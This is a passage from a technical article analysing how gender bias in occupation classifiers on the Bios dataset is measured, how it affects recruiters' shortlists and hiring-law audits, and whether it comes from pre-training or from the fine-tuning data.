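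The selection gap is the hardest to interpret, because a flawed classifier's gap can be closer to zero than a perfect one's. A perfect classifier would label 20% of these women and 80% of these men surgeons, a gap of −60, while the flawed classifier's gap is −52. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses a measure of this type on Bios, the total variation distance between women's and men's predicted occupations, which is half the sum of the absolute selection gaps over all the occupations. One small language model had a distance of 13.3% and another had 28.3%. The first was right for only 28.7% of biographies, against 47.1% for the second, so its smaller distance does not by itself show that it is fairer.

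### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Orgad and Belinkov also use three broader criteria from the fairness literature, which compare whole distributions of labels. Each one requires an equality to hold for every predicted occupation $r$ and every true occupation $y$:

- Independence: $P(\hat{Y}=r \mid G=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=r \mid G=\text{man})$
- Separation: $P(\hat{Y}=r \mid Y=y, G=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=r \mid Y=y, G=\text{man})$
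- Sufficiency: $P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=r, G=\text{woman}) = P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}=r, G=\text{man})$

Independence, or demographic parity, requires equal selection rates for both genders. Separation requires equal TPRs and, for each true occupation, the same distribution of wrong labels. If a classifier misses 30% of both female and male surgeons but labels the missed women as nurses and the missed men as physicians, the TPRs are equal but separation fails. Sufficiency requires equal precision and, among people wrongly given a label, the same mix of true occupations for both genders.

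*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that includes experiments on Bios, shows the error patterns directly by subtracting the women's confusion matrix from the men's. A confusion matrix is a table of true against predicted occupations. The diagonal of the difference contains the 28 TPR gaps, with the sign reversed because of the order of subtraction, and the other cells contain the differences in errors.

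For a single number, Orgad and Belinkov compare the distribution for each gender with the distribution for everyone, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_r p_r \log(p_r/q_r)$. This is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ. They then add up the results. In the invented example, the engineer's change lowers independence from 0.29 to 0.13 and separation from 0.15 to zero, but raises sufficiency from 0.37 to 0.61. (Zero is fair on all three.)

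Other papers use simpler versions. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for reducing bias in image and text classifiers, measures equalized odds as the average of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps. In the example, this average is 17.5 points before the change and zero after it.

All of these measures treat the women in an occupation as one group. A classifier could recognise female surgeons whose biographies read like a typical man's and miss those whose biographies read like a typical woman's, yet its TPR gap would be zero if it missed the same proportion of male and female surgeons. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) therefore sets a stricter standard that also counts any association between predictions and inferred social norms about gender as bias.

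### Turning 28 gaps into one number

A classifier for Bios has 28 TPR gaps, so comparing two classifiers usually means summarising them first. Adding up the gaps as they stand would let a positive gap for nurses cancel a negative one for surgeons. Researchers avoid this by ignoring the signs or by squaring the gaps. The most common summary is the RMS gap, which Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) introduced in *What's in a Name?*:

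$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y}\text{Gap}_y^2}$$

They squared the gaps so that large ones, which they were more interested in reducing, would count for more. They also report the largest gap. For an ordinary one-layer classifier on Bios, the RMS gap was 17.3 points but the largest was 51.1, so the RMS gap is a poor indicator of how large the gap can be in a classifier's worst occupation.

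Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, point out that several of these summaries belong to one family, the generalised mean

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the $v_i$ are the sizes of the gaps. Setting $p=1$ gives the plain average and $p=2$ gives the RMS gap. As $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches the largest gap. A researcher who picks a summary is therefore choosing how much more the worst occupations should count than the rest. Han, Baldwin and Cohn want papers to give a reason for that choice, along with the number of people in each group.

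Before the 28 gaps can be summarised, each group's true positive rate (TPR) has to be turned into a single figure per occupation, and papers do this differently. Some measure each group's distance from the average instead of the difference between women and men. With two groups, the average of those distances is half the ordinary gap, so the same classifier can look half as biased in one paper as in another. Other papers use ratios, which can differ even when the gaps are equal. TPRs of 90% and 80% are ten points apart, and so are 20% and 10%, but in the second case the classifier correctly identifies people in one group half as often as in the other.

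The next example shows how much the choice of summary can matter. Its shares of women are roughly those in Bios, and the other figures are invented. Gaps are given as fractions, so −0.20 means −20 percentage points.

| Occupation | Share of women | Biographies | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 15% | 1,000 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Architect | 24% | 1,000 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Teacher | 60% | 2,000 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
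| Professor | 45% | 6,000 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

After an engineer applies a treatment meant to reduce bias, the gaps for surgeons and architects shrink, but the gap for teachers grows from 5 to 8 points. Female professors did slightly better than male ones before the treatment and now do 5 points worse. So two of the four occupations have a larger gap than before.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
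| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| RMS gap | 0.115 | 0.074 |
| Largest absolute gap | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average absolute gap, weighted by size | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Gap-share correlation | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The RMS gap falls by more than a third. Surgeons alone account for three quarters of the sum of squared gaps before mitigation, so a method that narrows the gap for surgeons can widen some others and still lower the RMS. Weighting each occupation by its number of biographies leads to the opposite conclusion, because most of the biographies are of professors.

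Weighting occupations by size makes sense if the aim is to minimise the number of people treated unequally, but on Bios the result would depend largely on professors. Without weights, every occupation counts equally, even though the dataset's proportions imply about 34 female rappers and over 13,000 female professors in the original test set. Classifying one more female rapper correctly raises the women's TPR for that occupation by about 3 points, so chance can have a large effect on the gap. Since neither weighting suits every purpose, I think the only real solution is to publish all 28 gaps alongside the chosen summary.

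The gap-share correlation instead measures whether the classifier tends to miss women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. It ignores the size of the gaps, so it can be high when they are tiny or zero when they are very large. If every gap in the "before" column shrank to a tenth of its size, the RMS gap would fall from 0.115 to 0.0115, but the correlation would still be 0.97. It would also stay at 0.97 if the TPR for women dropped by another 30 points in all four occupations.

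### What balancing the test set changes

Orgad and Belinkov tested how much these measures depend on who is in the test set. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on the usual Bios training data and evaluated it on the original test set and on two altered versions, one oversampled and one subsampled to have equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The correlations below are with the share of women in the *training* data, which was the same for all three tests.

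| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| TPR gap, sum of absolute values | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Precision gap, sum of absolute values | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
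| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR results barely change because each TPR covers one gender in one occupation. Discarding male surgeons at random has no effect on the rate for female surgeons and, on average, doesn't change the rate for male surgeons. The sum of 2.35 averages about 8 percentage points per occupation on all three test sets.

Precision depends on the mix of people, so the precision gap can change sign even when the classifier stays the same. The invented surgeons and nurses show how. With 100 people kept in each of the four groups, the classifier from before the engineer's change labels 60 female surgeons and 5 female nurses as surgeons, so its precision for women is 92%. It labels 80 male surgeons and 20 male nurses as surgeons, so its precision for men is 80%. The precision gap goes from −19 points to +12 for surgeons, and from about +40 to −10 for nurses.

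On the original test set, a woman the classifier labels *nurse* usually is one, because so many of the women are nurses. Balancing the test set removes that advantage. The classifier still labels women *nurse* too often, as it learned to in training, and more of those labels are now wrong. Orgad and Belinkov also explain the reversal this way.

The independence gap falls almost to zero because, once women and men have the same occupations in the same proportions, a perfect classifier assigns each label to both groups equally often.

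The fall in separation is harder to explain, because separation, like the TPR, is calculated within each occupation. Balancing the test set can lower it because the measure compares each gender with everyone in the occupation. In a field that is 90% female, "everyone" is nearly the same as the women, so the men are far from this reference point. In a balanced test set, the reference point lies halfway between the two groups, and the total across the two genders is smaller. In the invented example, balancing lowers separation from 0.15 to 0.10. But when the differences between the groups are small, this effect can at most halve the total, and Orgad and Belinkov's figure fell by a factor of ten. Something else in the calculation probably contributed, such as the handling of labels that one gender never receives.

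The two sufficiency results also differ widely (0.74 and 9.15), even though both test sets are balanced. Subsampling leaves very few people in some occupations, and measuring sufficiency splits them further by predicted label, so chance may explain much of the difference.

Orgad and Belinkov conclude that a test set should be as unbiased as possible and that balanced ones are preferable. This is a good argument if the aim is to find out what a classifier learned, because precision on the original test set depends on both the classifier's behaviour and the make-up of each profession. A researcher who saw only the 0.71 could easily misread it.

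However, a recruiter searching for surgeons among real people wants to know how many of the women and how many of the men in the results are surgeons. A test set with equal numbers of female and male surgeons produces the wrong estimate of this. Subsampling also discards most of the nurses and surgeons, and oversampling only repeats existing biographies. Balancing has almost no benefit for TPR gaps, which most work on Bios uses. For precision, a researcher can keep every biography and give more weight to those from the smaller group, which produces the balanced figure alongside the original one.

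## How large are the gaps, and what do they do to a shortlist?

In the first measurements on Bios, from 2019, a bag-of-words classifier correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons in the test set and 54.5% of the female ones, a TPR gap of −16.5 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted the gaps for all 28 occupations against the share of women in each. With names and pronouns left in the text, the correlation was 0.85 for the bag-of-words classifier, 0.86 for averaged word vectors and 0.82 for the recurrent network. So the classifiers tended to miss women more often than men in mostly male occupations, and the reverse in mostly female ones.

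Those classifiers all predate the use of BERT on Bios, but the pattern has persisted. Orgad and Belinkov's fine-tuned RoBERTa had a gap-share correlation of 0.78, and its gaps averaged about 8 points. It is harder to tell whether the average gap has shrunk since 2019, because De-Arteaga and colleagues charted their gaps without giving an average. Chen and colleagues reported an RMS gap of 7.5 points for BERT, but they used an easier version of the task, so their figure doesn't show whether the gap has shrunk.

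### Language models that never trained on the labels

An engineer can also skip the training and give a large language model a biography and the list of 28 occupations, which is called a zero-shot test. In October 2026, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* reported such a test on 30,000 biographies with 16 open models of 0.36 to 9 billion parameters, each restricted to answering with an occupation from the list. The most accurate, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was right for 74.6% of biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues got 78.2% using only word occurrences, so for models of this size, training on labelled examples still gives higher accuracy than relying on general knowledge.

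The fairness measure in that test, the total variation distance, ranged from 13.3% to 28.7%, and 15 of the 16 models were above 20%. Unlike a TPR gap, this distance wouldn't be zero for a perfect classifier. Nurses are about 9% of the women in Bios and less than 1% of the men, so nurses alone would put a perfect classifier's distance above 8%. Gemma's 23.5% therefore includes real differences between women's and men's occupations as well as the model's mistakes.

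*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for debiasing language models, reports TPR gaps. Before debiasing, Llama 3.1 was right for 76.4% of the women and 69.2% of the men, and its RMS gap was 28.5 points. The paper also gives a figure of 6.05, which it describes only as the difference in TPR between men and women. This figure is probably so much smaller than the RMS gap because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

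An RMS gap of 28.5 is very large, but some of it may be noise, because the test used a "lightweight" version of Bios in which some occupations may include very few women or very few men. The figure is good evidence that Llama's gaps don't all favour the same gender, and weaker evidence that they are larger than a fine-tuned encoder's.

### From a gap to a shortlist

A recruiter sees the people whom the classifier found, so what matters is how a TPR gap changes the mix of women and men among them. Let $\pi$ be the share of women among the people who really have an occupation $y$. The classifier correctly identifies a fraction $\pi\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}$ of them who are women and a fraction $(1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}$ who are men. By Bayes' rule, the share of women among those correctly identified is

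$$P(\text{woman} \mid \hat{Y}=Y=y)=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}+(1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

The share of men has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \hat{Y}=Y=y)}{P(\text{man} \mid \hat{Y}=Y=y)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

If the classifier misses women more often than men, the last fraction is below 1, so the odds that a correctly identified person is a woman are lower than in the occupation as a whole. Women therefore make up a smaller share of the correctly identified people than of the occupation.

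De-Arteaga and colleagues state the theorem for a gender that is already in the minority. The algebra works without this condition, but a lower TPR compounds an existing imbalance only when the condition holds. If women were 90% of an occupation and had the lower TPR, the people the classifier correctly identified would be more balanced by gender than the occupation itself.

In a group of 1,000 surgeons with the test set's gender proportions, 146 would be women and 854 would be men. The bag-of-words classifier would identify about 80 of the women (54.5%) and 606 of the men (71%) as surgeons. Women's share would therefore fall from 14.6% of the whole group to 11.6% of the 686 identified. A recruiter who drew 100 names at random from those 686 would expect about 12 women, compared with about 15 from the whole group.

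The size of the loss depends on the ratio of the two rates, which can't be worked out from the gap in percentage points alone. If a classifier found 95% of the male surgeons and 78.5% of the female surgeons, the same gap of −16.5 points, women would make up 12.4% of the surgeons found. If it found 25% and 8.5%, they would make up 5.5%.

A real list of search results also includes people the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons. If many of them are female physicians, women's share of the list could be well above 11.6% and might even look normal, although the classifier missed 66 of the 146 female surgeons.

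De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the theorem to an idea from political philosophy, that people have a duty not to harm others through actions that draw on an earlier injustice and make it worse. Whether a classifier violates this duty depends on why women are 14.6% of surgeons, which Bios doesn't show. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the cause is discrimination.

### Repeated use

A loss of three percentage points can compound over repeated rounds of selection, as De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in a simulation. They fitted a straight line to the recurrent network's gaps to predict an occupation's TPR gap from its gender balance. They then applied the Bayes formula ten times, each time using the people correctly identified in one round as the whole candidate pool for the next. As the minority's share shrinks, the line predicts a wider gap, which shrinks the share further. Because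 the same gap can come from different pairs of TPRs, they show a band of outcomes for each starting balance.

(The update formula in the paper adds the gap where the paper's own definition requires subtracting it. Taken literally, it would make the minority grow, so this is probably a misprint.)

A simpler version that holds the surgeons' rates fixed shows how much the result depends on the assumption about the pool. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.545/0.71, or 0.77.

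| Rounds | Women among remaining surgeons | Surgeons remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 11.6% | 686 |
| 2 | 9.2% | 474 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 161 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 28 |

After ten rounds, women have almost disappeared from the pool, but so have surgeons as a whole, because a surgeon whom the classifier misses once never returns and no new surgeons join. If new surgeons made up half of each round's pool, and 14.6% of them were women, the share of women in the pool would settle at about 12% instead of heading towards zero.

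The calculation also treats each round as a fresh chance to miss people. Running one classifier twice on the same biographies gives the same answers, so the second run would remove nobody else. Losses accumulate only if something changes between rounds, such as the biographies or the classifier. A career with several selection stages, each using a different system, might come close to this. The simulation is a good argument that small gaps can add up, but it isn't a forecast of the surgical workforce.

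### Training on generated text

Language models can also influence later models through training data, because they now write some of the text on the web. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether this feedback widens the gaps. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text-generating model, so their results don't transfer directly to BERT.

They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bios, with equal numbers for every occupation. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote a new set of biographies and was trained on them. In the *seeded* version, it was given the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, which made about 52% of the text synthetic. In the *few-shot* version, it was given three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete one.

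After each round, the model classified real test biographies by choosing between the correct occupation and one fixed alternative. For a nurse's biography, for example, the options were always nurse and physician. The table gives some of the TPR gaps in percentage points, converted to women's TPR minus men's.

| Occupation (alternative) | Before synthetic text | After five seeded rounds | After five few-shot rounds |
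|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney (paralegal) | −20.5 | −49.0 | −0.2 |
| Nurse (physician) | +8.8 | +42.8 | +28.7 |
| Professor (teacher) | −21.7 | −31.2 | −4.2 |
| Pastor (teacher) | −43.8 | −42.3 | −36.1 |
| Filmmaker (photographer) | +2.6 | +28.7 | +16.0 |
| Surgeon (dentist) | −4.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| RMS gap, all 28 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

In the seeded version, the gap widened for 20 of the 28 occupations. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise in the sum of squared gaps. The model increasingly misclassified female attorneys as paralegals and male nurses as physicians. Names and pronouns have the most influence on choices like these, between occupations with similar vocabulary but different gender balances.

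The small gap for surgeons is also due to the alternatives, since the model only had to tell surgeons from dentists. It doesn't contradict the gap of −16.5 points from 2019, when a classifier had to tell surgeons from people in 27 other occupations.

The few-shot result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The RMS gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round, then fell almost to its starting level. Over the five rounds, accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%, on a task where guessing would give 50%. The gap may therefore have shrunk only because the model got worse.

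Proskurina and colleagues also ran both versions with a restart, in which each round's model learned from the newest synthetic text but did not start from the previous model's weights. The RMS gap ended at 17.9 points with seeds and 18.9 with examples. In three of the four set-ups, the gap ended between 4.7 and 6.2 points higher than before the synthetic text.

The researchers conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first seeded round supports this: the RMS gap rose by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved. By the fifth round, though, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1% to 32.1%, which anyone monitoring it would have noticed. Results for single occupations also vary widely between rounds. The gap for fashion models was +21.4 points after the fourth seeded round and −23.6 after the fifth, so the direction of change in the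 RMS gap is more trustworthy than most of the individual figures.

Training on human-written biographies also raised the RMS gap, from 10.3 points to 13.2. Synthetic text increased it further.

### What hiring law counts

Measuring a TPR gap for surgeons requires knowing who really is a surgeon. Employers rarely have equivalent information about job applicants, because nobody knows how well the rejected ones would have done. Hiring rules therefore often use the selection rate, the share of each group's applicants the employer selects. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

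New York City's Local Law 144 requires a similar calculation for automated hiring tools. Employers who use these tools must have an independent auditor check them every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark. An auditor couldn't do the full calculation on Bios, which has no labels for race.

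The two approaches coincide when everyone who applies for a surgeon's job is a surgeon, because the share whom the classifier selects is then its TPR. In that case, the 2019 classifier's ratio would be 54.5/71, or 0.77, just below four fifths. The same ratio reduced the share of women from 14.6% to 11.6%.

Selection rates are harder to interpret when the pool is mixed, as it usually is. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assigned certain occupations to women and men in Bios, again without training it on the labels. The nurses and physicians came from a healthcare group of about 95,000 people, and the teachers from an education group of about 134,000.

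| Predicted occupation | Women | Men | Women minus men | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 30.0% | 2.8% | +27.2 | 0.09 |
| Physician | 42.3% | 57.1% | −14.8 | 0.74 |
| Teacher | 9.8% | 3.5% | +6.3 | 0.36 |

All three ratios are below 0.8. Biswas and colleagues class nurse as "very unfair" and teacher as "near-fair", based on percentage-point differences. By the ratio, physician is the closest to equal, and the model labels men as teachers only about a third as often as it does women.

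Even a perfect classifier would show a larger gender gap for nurses on this measure than Llama's 27 points. By the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, about 35% of the women and 4% of the men in the healthcare group are nurses, if the group includes all the nurses in the dataset, so correct labels would produce a gap of about 31 points.

The physician figures are more worrying. Women and men are almost equally common among the physicians in Proskurina and colleagues' test data. If that also holds for the healthcare group, a perfect classifier's ratio would be between about 0.91 and 0.96. Llama's 0.74 is well below that, so the group's make-up can't explain the whole difference. Without information about true occupations, the selection rates would have made nurse look like the bigger problem.

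Equal selection rates can also hide a TPR gap. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are surgeons. A classifier that selects 40 male surgeons, 25 female surgeons and 15 women who aren't surgeons has a selection-rate ratio of 1, although it found 80% of the male surgeons and 50% of the female ones. An employer who can check even a sample of applicants' true occupations should calculate both the ratio and the TPR gap.

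The EU's AI Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A classifier that determines which candidates a recruiter sees would probably qualify, though not every AI system used in employment does, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The duties for these systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The new starting date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin and to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act will require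 providers to examine their training data for possible bias, but it sets no maximum TPR gap or minimum selection ratio.

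## Does the bias come from pre-training or from the fine-tuning data?

A BERT-style occupation classifier can learn that nurses are usually women from its pre-training text or from the labelled biographies used for fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the idea that stereotypes learned in pre-training carry over into the fine-tuned classifier, where they can harm people. If that is right, the few companies that pre-train encoders could remove the stereotypes once, and everyone who fine-tunes those encoders would benefit. If the fine-tuning data matter more, each engineer has to deal with the bias in their own dataset.

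### Measuring bias before fine-tuning

Testing the hypothesis requires an *intrinsic* measure, which assesses bias in a model before it is trained to predict occupations. An *extrinsic* measure, such as the TPR gap, assesses bias in a model's results on a task.

The most common intrinsic measure for older word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions. The bias score is high if male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. A variant called SEAT applies the same idea to encoders like BERT.

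Steed and colleagues used a *pronoun ranking* score instead, adapted from work by Kurita and colleagues. It relies on the blank-filling task from pre-training. The model fills the blank in a sentence such as "___ is a surgeon", and the score compares the probabilities of "she" and "he". Because a model may favour "he" in any sentence, the score corrects for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden too. For an occupation $y$,

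$$\text{Score}_y=\log\frac{p_{\text{she},y}}{\pi_{\text{she},y}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{he},y}}{\pi_{\text{he},y}}$$

where $p$ is a pronoun's probability beside the occupation and $\pi$ is its probability with the occupation hidden.

Suppose a model assigns "she" a probability of 15% and "he" 60% when the sentence contains "surgeon", but 25% and 50% when the occupation is hidden. The score is log(0.15/0.25) − log(0.60/0.50), or −0.69, which means the word "surgeon" halves the odds of "she" against "he". Without dividing by the hidden-occupation probabilities, the score would be −1.39, and half of that would come from the model's general preference for "he".

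### RoBERTa with and without pre-training

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on scrubbed Bios to measure the effect of proxies such as "mother" rather than of pronouns. For each occupation, they divided the women's TPR by the men's instead of subtracting. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, added random noise to the token embeddings, or applied the debiasing method Sent-Debias.

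Sent-Debias finds the main directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ in which vectors change when someone swaps the gendered words in a sentence. It then subtracts each vector's component along those directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}-\gamma\sum_j\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}_j\rangle\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The standard method sets $\gamma=1$, which removes the component entirely. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50.

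The table gives the correlation between each altered model's bias and the unmodified model's bias across the 28 occupations. The unmodified model reached 86.3% accuracy. A correlation near 1 means the alteration left the pattern of bias almost unchanged.

| Change before fine-tuning | Accuracy on Bios | Pronoun scores, before fine-tuning | TPR ratios, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (no pre-training) | 80.4% | −0.08 | 0.93 |
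| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Sent-Debias, $\gamma=50$ | – | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Random weights erased the original pronoun scores, but the fine-tuned classifier still had nearly the same pattern of TPR ratios. Uniform noise left the pronoun scores mostly intact but changed the TPR ratios more than any other treatment. The bias transfer hypothesis predicts neither result.

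Like the gap-share correlation, these correlations don't measure the size of the bias. But Steed and colleagues report that the ratios stayed roughly the same at every strength of Sent-Debias. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised, the same ratio as for the 2019 bag-of-words classifier, which had no pre-training.

The result for $\gamma=50$ is weaker evidence than it seems, and the standard setting is a fairer test. At $\gamma=50$, Sent-Debias reverses the gender component and makes it 49 times as large, so the vectors still contain plenty of gender information for fine-tuning to use.

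The random-weights result is the strongest evidence here, because it shows that the biographies alone can produce the pattern. It doesn't show that pre-training contributes nothing. If a model can learn the same association from either source, removing one may change very little. A better test of pre-training's contribution is to remove the association from the biographies and measure the remaining bias. Steed and colleagues tried this by balancing the pronouns within each occupation, and the pre-trained model's gaps barely changed. Either pre-training or subtler differences between the biographies must have been enough to sustain them.

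### Which occupations have the largest gaps

Before any treatment, the pronoun scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the log TPR ratios, so the pre-trained model's stereotypes did predict the classifier's bias to some extent. Steed and colleagues used a regression to check whether the make-up of the biographies could explain this:

$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Score}_y+\beta_2\,s_y+\dots$$

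Here $s_y$ is the share of she/her biographies in the occupation, and the dots stand for adjustments for the template sentence and the model version.

Across all the pre-trained versions, $\beta_2$ was 0.633, so increasing the share of she/her biographies by ten percentage points raises the predicted TPR ratio by 6.5% ($e^{0.0633} \approx 1.065$). The coefficient on the pronoun score, $\beta_1$, was only −0.018. A fall of 0.3 in the score, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, corresponds to a 0.5% rise in the ratio. This effect is tiny and has the wrong sign, because under the hypothesis, weakening the link between "nurse" and "she" would lower women's TPR relative to men's.

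For the unmodified model alone, the pronoun score explained 3% of the variation in the log ratios. Adding the share of women raised this to 50%.

The regression probably understates the role of pre-training, though. A correlation of 0.43 across occupations would account for 18% of the variation, compared with 3% in the regression. The regression uses each template sentence separately, and the noise in single templates makes the score look less informative than it is. The 140 rows for the unmodified model are also 28 occupations repeated across five templates, so they provide less evidence than 140 independent rows would.

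A bigger problem with interpreting $\beta_2$ is that an occupation's share of she/her biographies may also measure how strongly the pre-training text associates that occupation with women. As Steed and colleagues point out, the share of women among nurses in Bios reflects the same society that produced the pre-training text. The regression can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of pre-training, so the claim that the fine-tuning data matter more depends mainly on the random-weights experiment.

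Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT-base. As before, random weights and uniform noise made little difference to the classifier's bias, and the share of women predicted it better than the pronoun score did. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she", and fine-tuned again. The bias shrank for every occupation in the pre-trained model and almost disappeared in the model without pre-training.

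The difference between those two models suggests that pre-training adds some bias. A pre-trained encoder can still connect less obvious words with gender after the 75 most obvious ones are deleted. Part of the difference may also be because a model without pre-training is a weaker classifier. Either way, the difference counts against the claim in the paper's title.

### Mitigation in an intermediate step

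Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that mitigation can survive later fine-tuning. They split Bios into two halves, A and B, and trained RoBERTa on A with a form of adversarial training. This method trains the encoder to produce vectors that help one classifier predict occupation but make it harder for a second to predict gender. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on B without mitigation.

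| Training | Accuracy | Average TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on B only | 85.5% | 13.8 |
| Ordinary training on A, then on B | 85.8% | 12.6 |
| Mitigation on A, then ordinary training on B | 85.9% | 12.0 |
| Mitigation on B directly | 85.1% | 9.6 |

The gap fell from 13.8 points to 12.0, but ordinary training on A, without mitigation, also lowered it by 1.2 points. Mitigation accounts for only the remaining 0.6 points, and results typically varied by about 0.5 between runs. The benefit that carried over on Bios was therefore small and may be due to chance. Mitigating on B directly worked much better.

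Jin and colleagues had clearer success with hate speech detection. When the two rounds of training used separate halves of one dataset, a measure of unequal false alarms was 17.7 with ordinary training in both rounds and 10.0 with mitigation in the first.

They also tested whether bias learned from Bios affects a different task. They trained RoBERTa on Bios and then on coreference resolution, and tested it on WinoBias. Without Bios, its scores on the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves of WinoBias differed by 8.0 points. The difference was 10.5 points after ordinary training on Bios and 9.3 when that training included mitigation. Training on biographies first therefore seems to have made the coreference model more biased.

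These findings conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than they seem to. The average gap fell by about 13%, from 13.8 to 12.0. If every gap shrank by that proportion, the correlations in the Steed experiment would not show the change.

The interventions also differ in whether the encoder has already learned the task. After the first round, Jin's encoder could already predict occupations from vectors that contained less gender information, so the second round had less to change. In the hate-speech experiments, the influence of words such as "Muslim" started low and stayed low throughout the second round. Sent-Debias alters an encoder that hasn't learned the task, so fine-tuning then has to change it a great deal, on biographies where using gender improves accuracy.

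### Prompting a model without fine-tuning it

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the earlier studies gave a false impression that bias in pre-trained models doesn't matter. They tested four text-generating models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on WinoBias. They measured how much more often each model linked each occupation to a male pronoun than to a female one, first using the model's raw probabilities for the next words and then after giving it a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 for every model.

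The prompting experiment is a much easier test for the bias transfer hypothesis to pass than the Steed experiment, because prompting doesn't change any weights and both measurements used the same sentences and formula. In the Steed experiment, the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of biographies between the two measurements, which used different texts and formulas. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause.

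The correlation also does not show how much the bias fell. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average bias dropped from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt that contained no examples, although the ranking of the occupations hardly changed.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared two of the models before and after instruction tuning, a type of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Although instruction tuning changes the weights, the correlations between the versions before and after it were 0.98 and 0.99, so fine-tuning doesn't always overwrite the pattern from pre-training. This is likely because instruction data contain little information about which gender goes with which occupation, whereas Bios contains strong gender associations.

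The source of the bias depends on how the classifier was built. A Llama model that classifies biographies without training on Bios can't have learned its bias from the Bios labels. In a fine-tuned encoder, the labelled biographies alone can produce the bias.

### Do intrinsic scores predict bias on a task?

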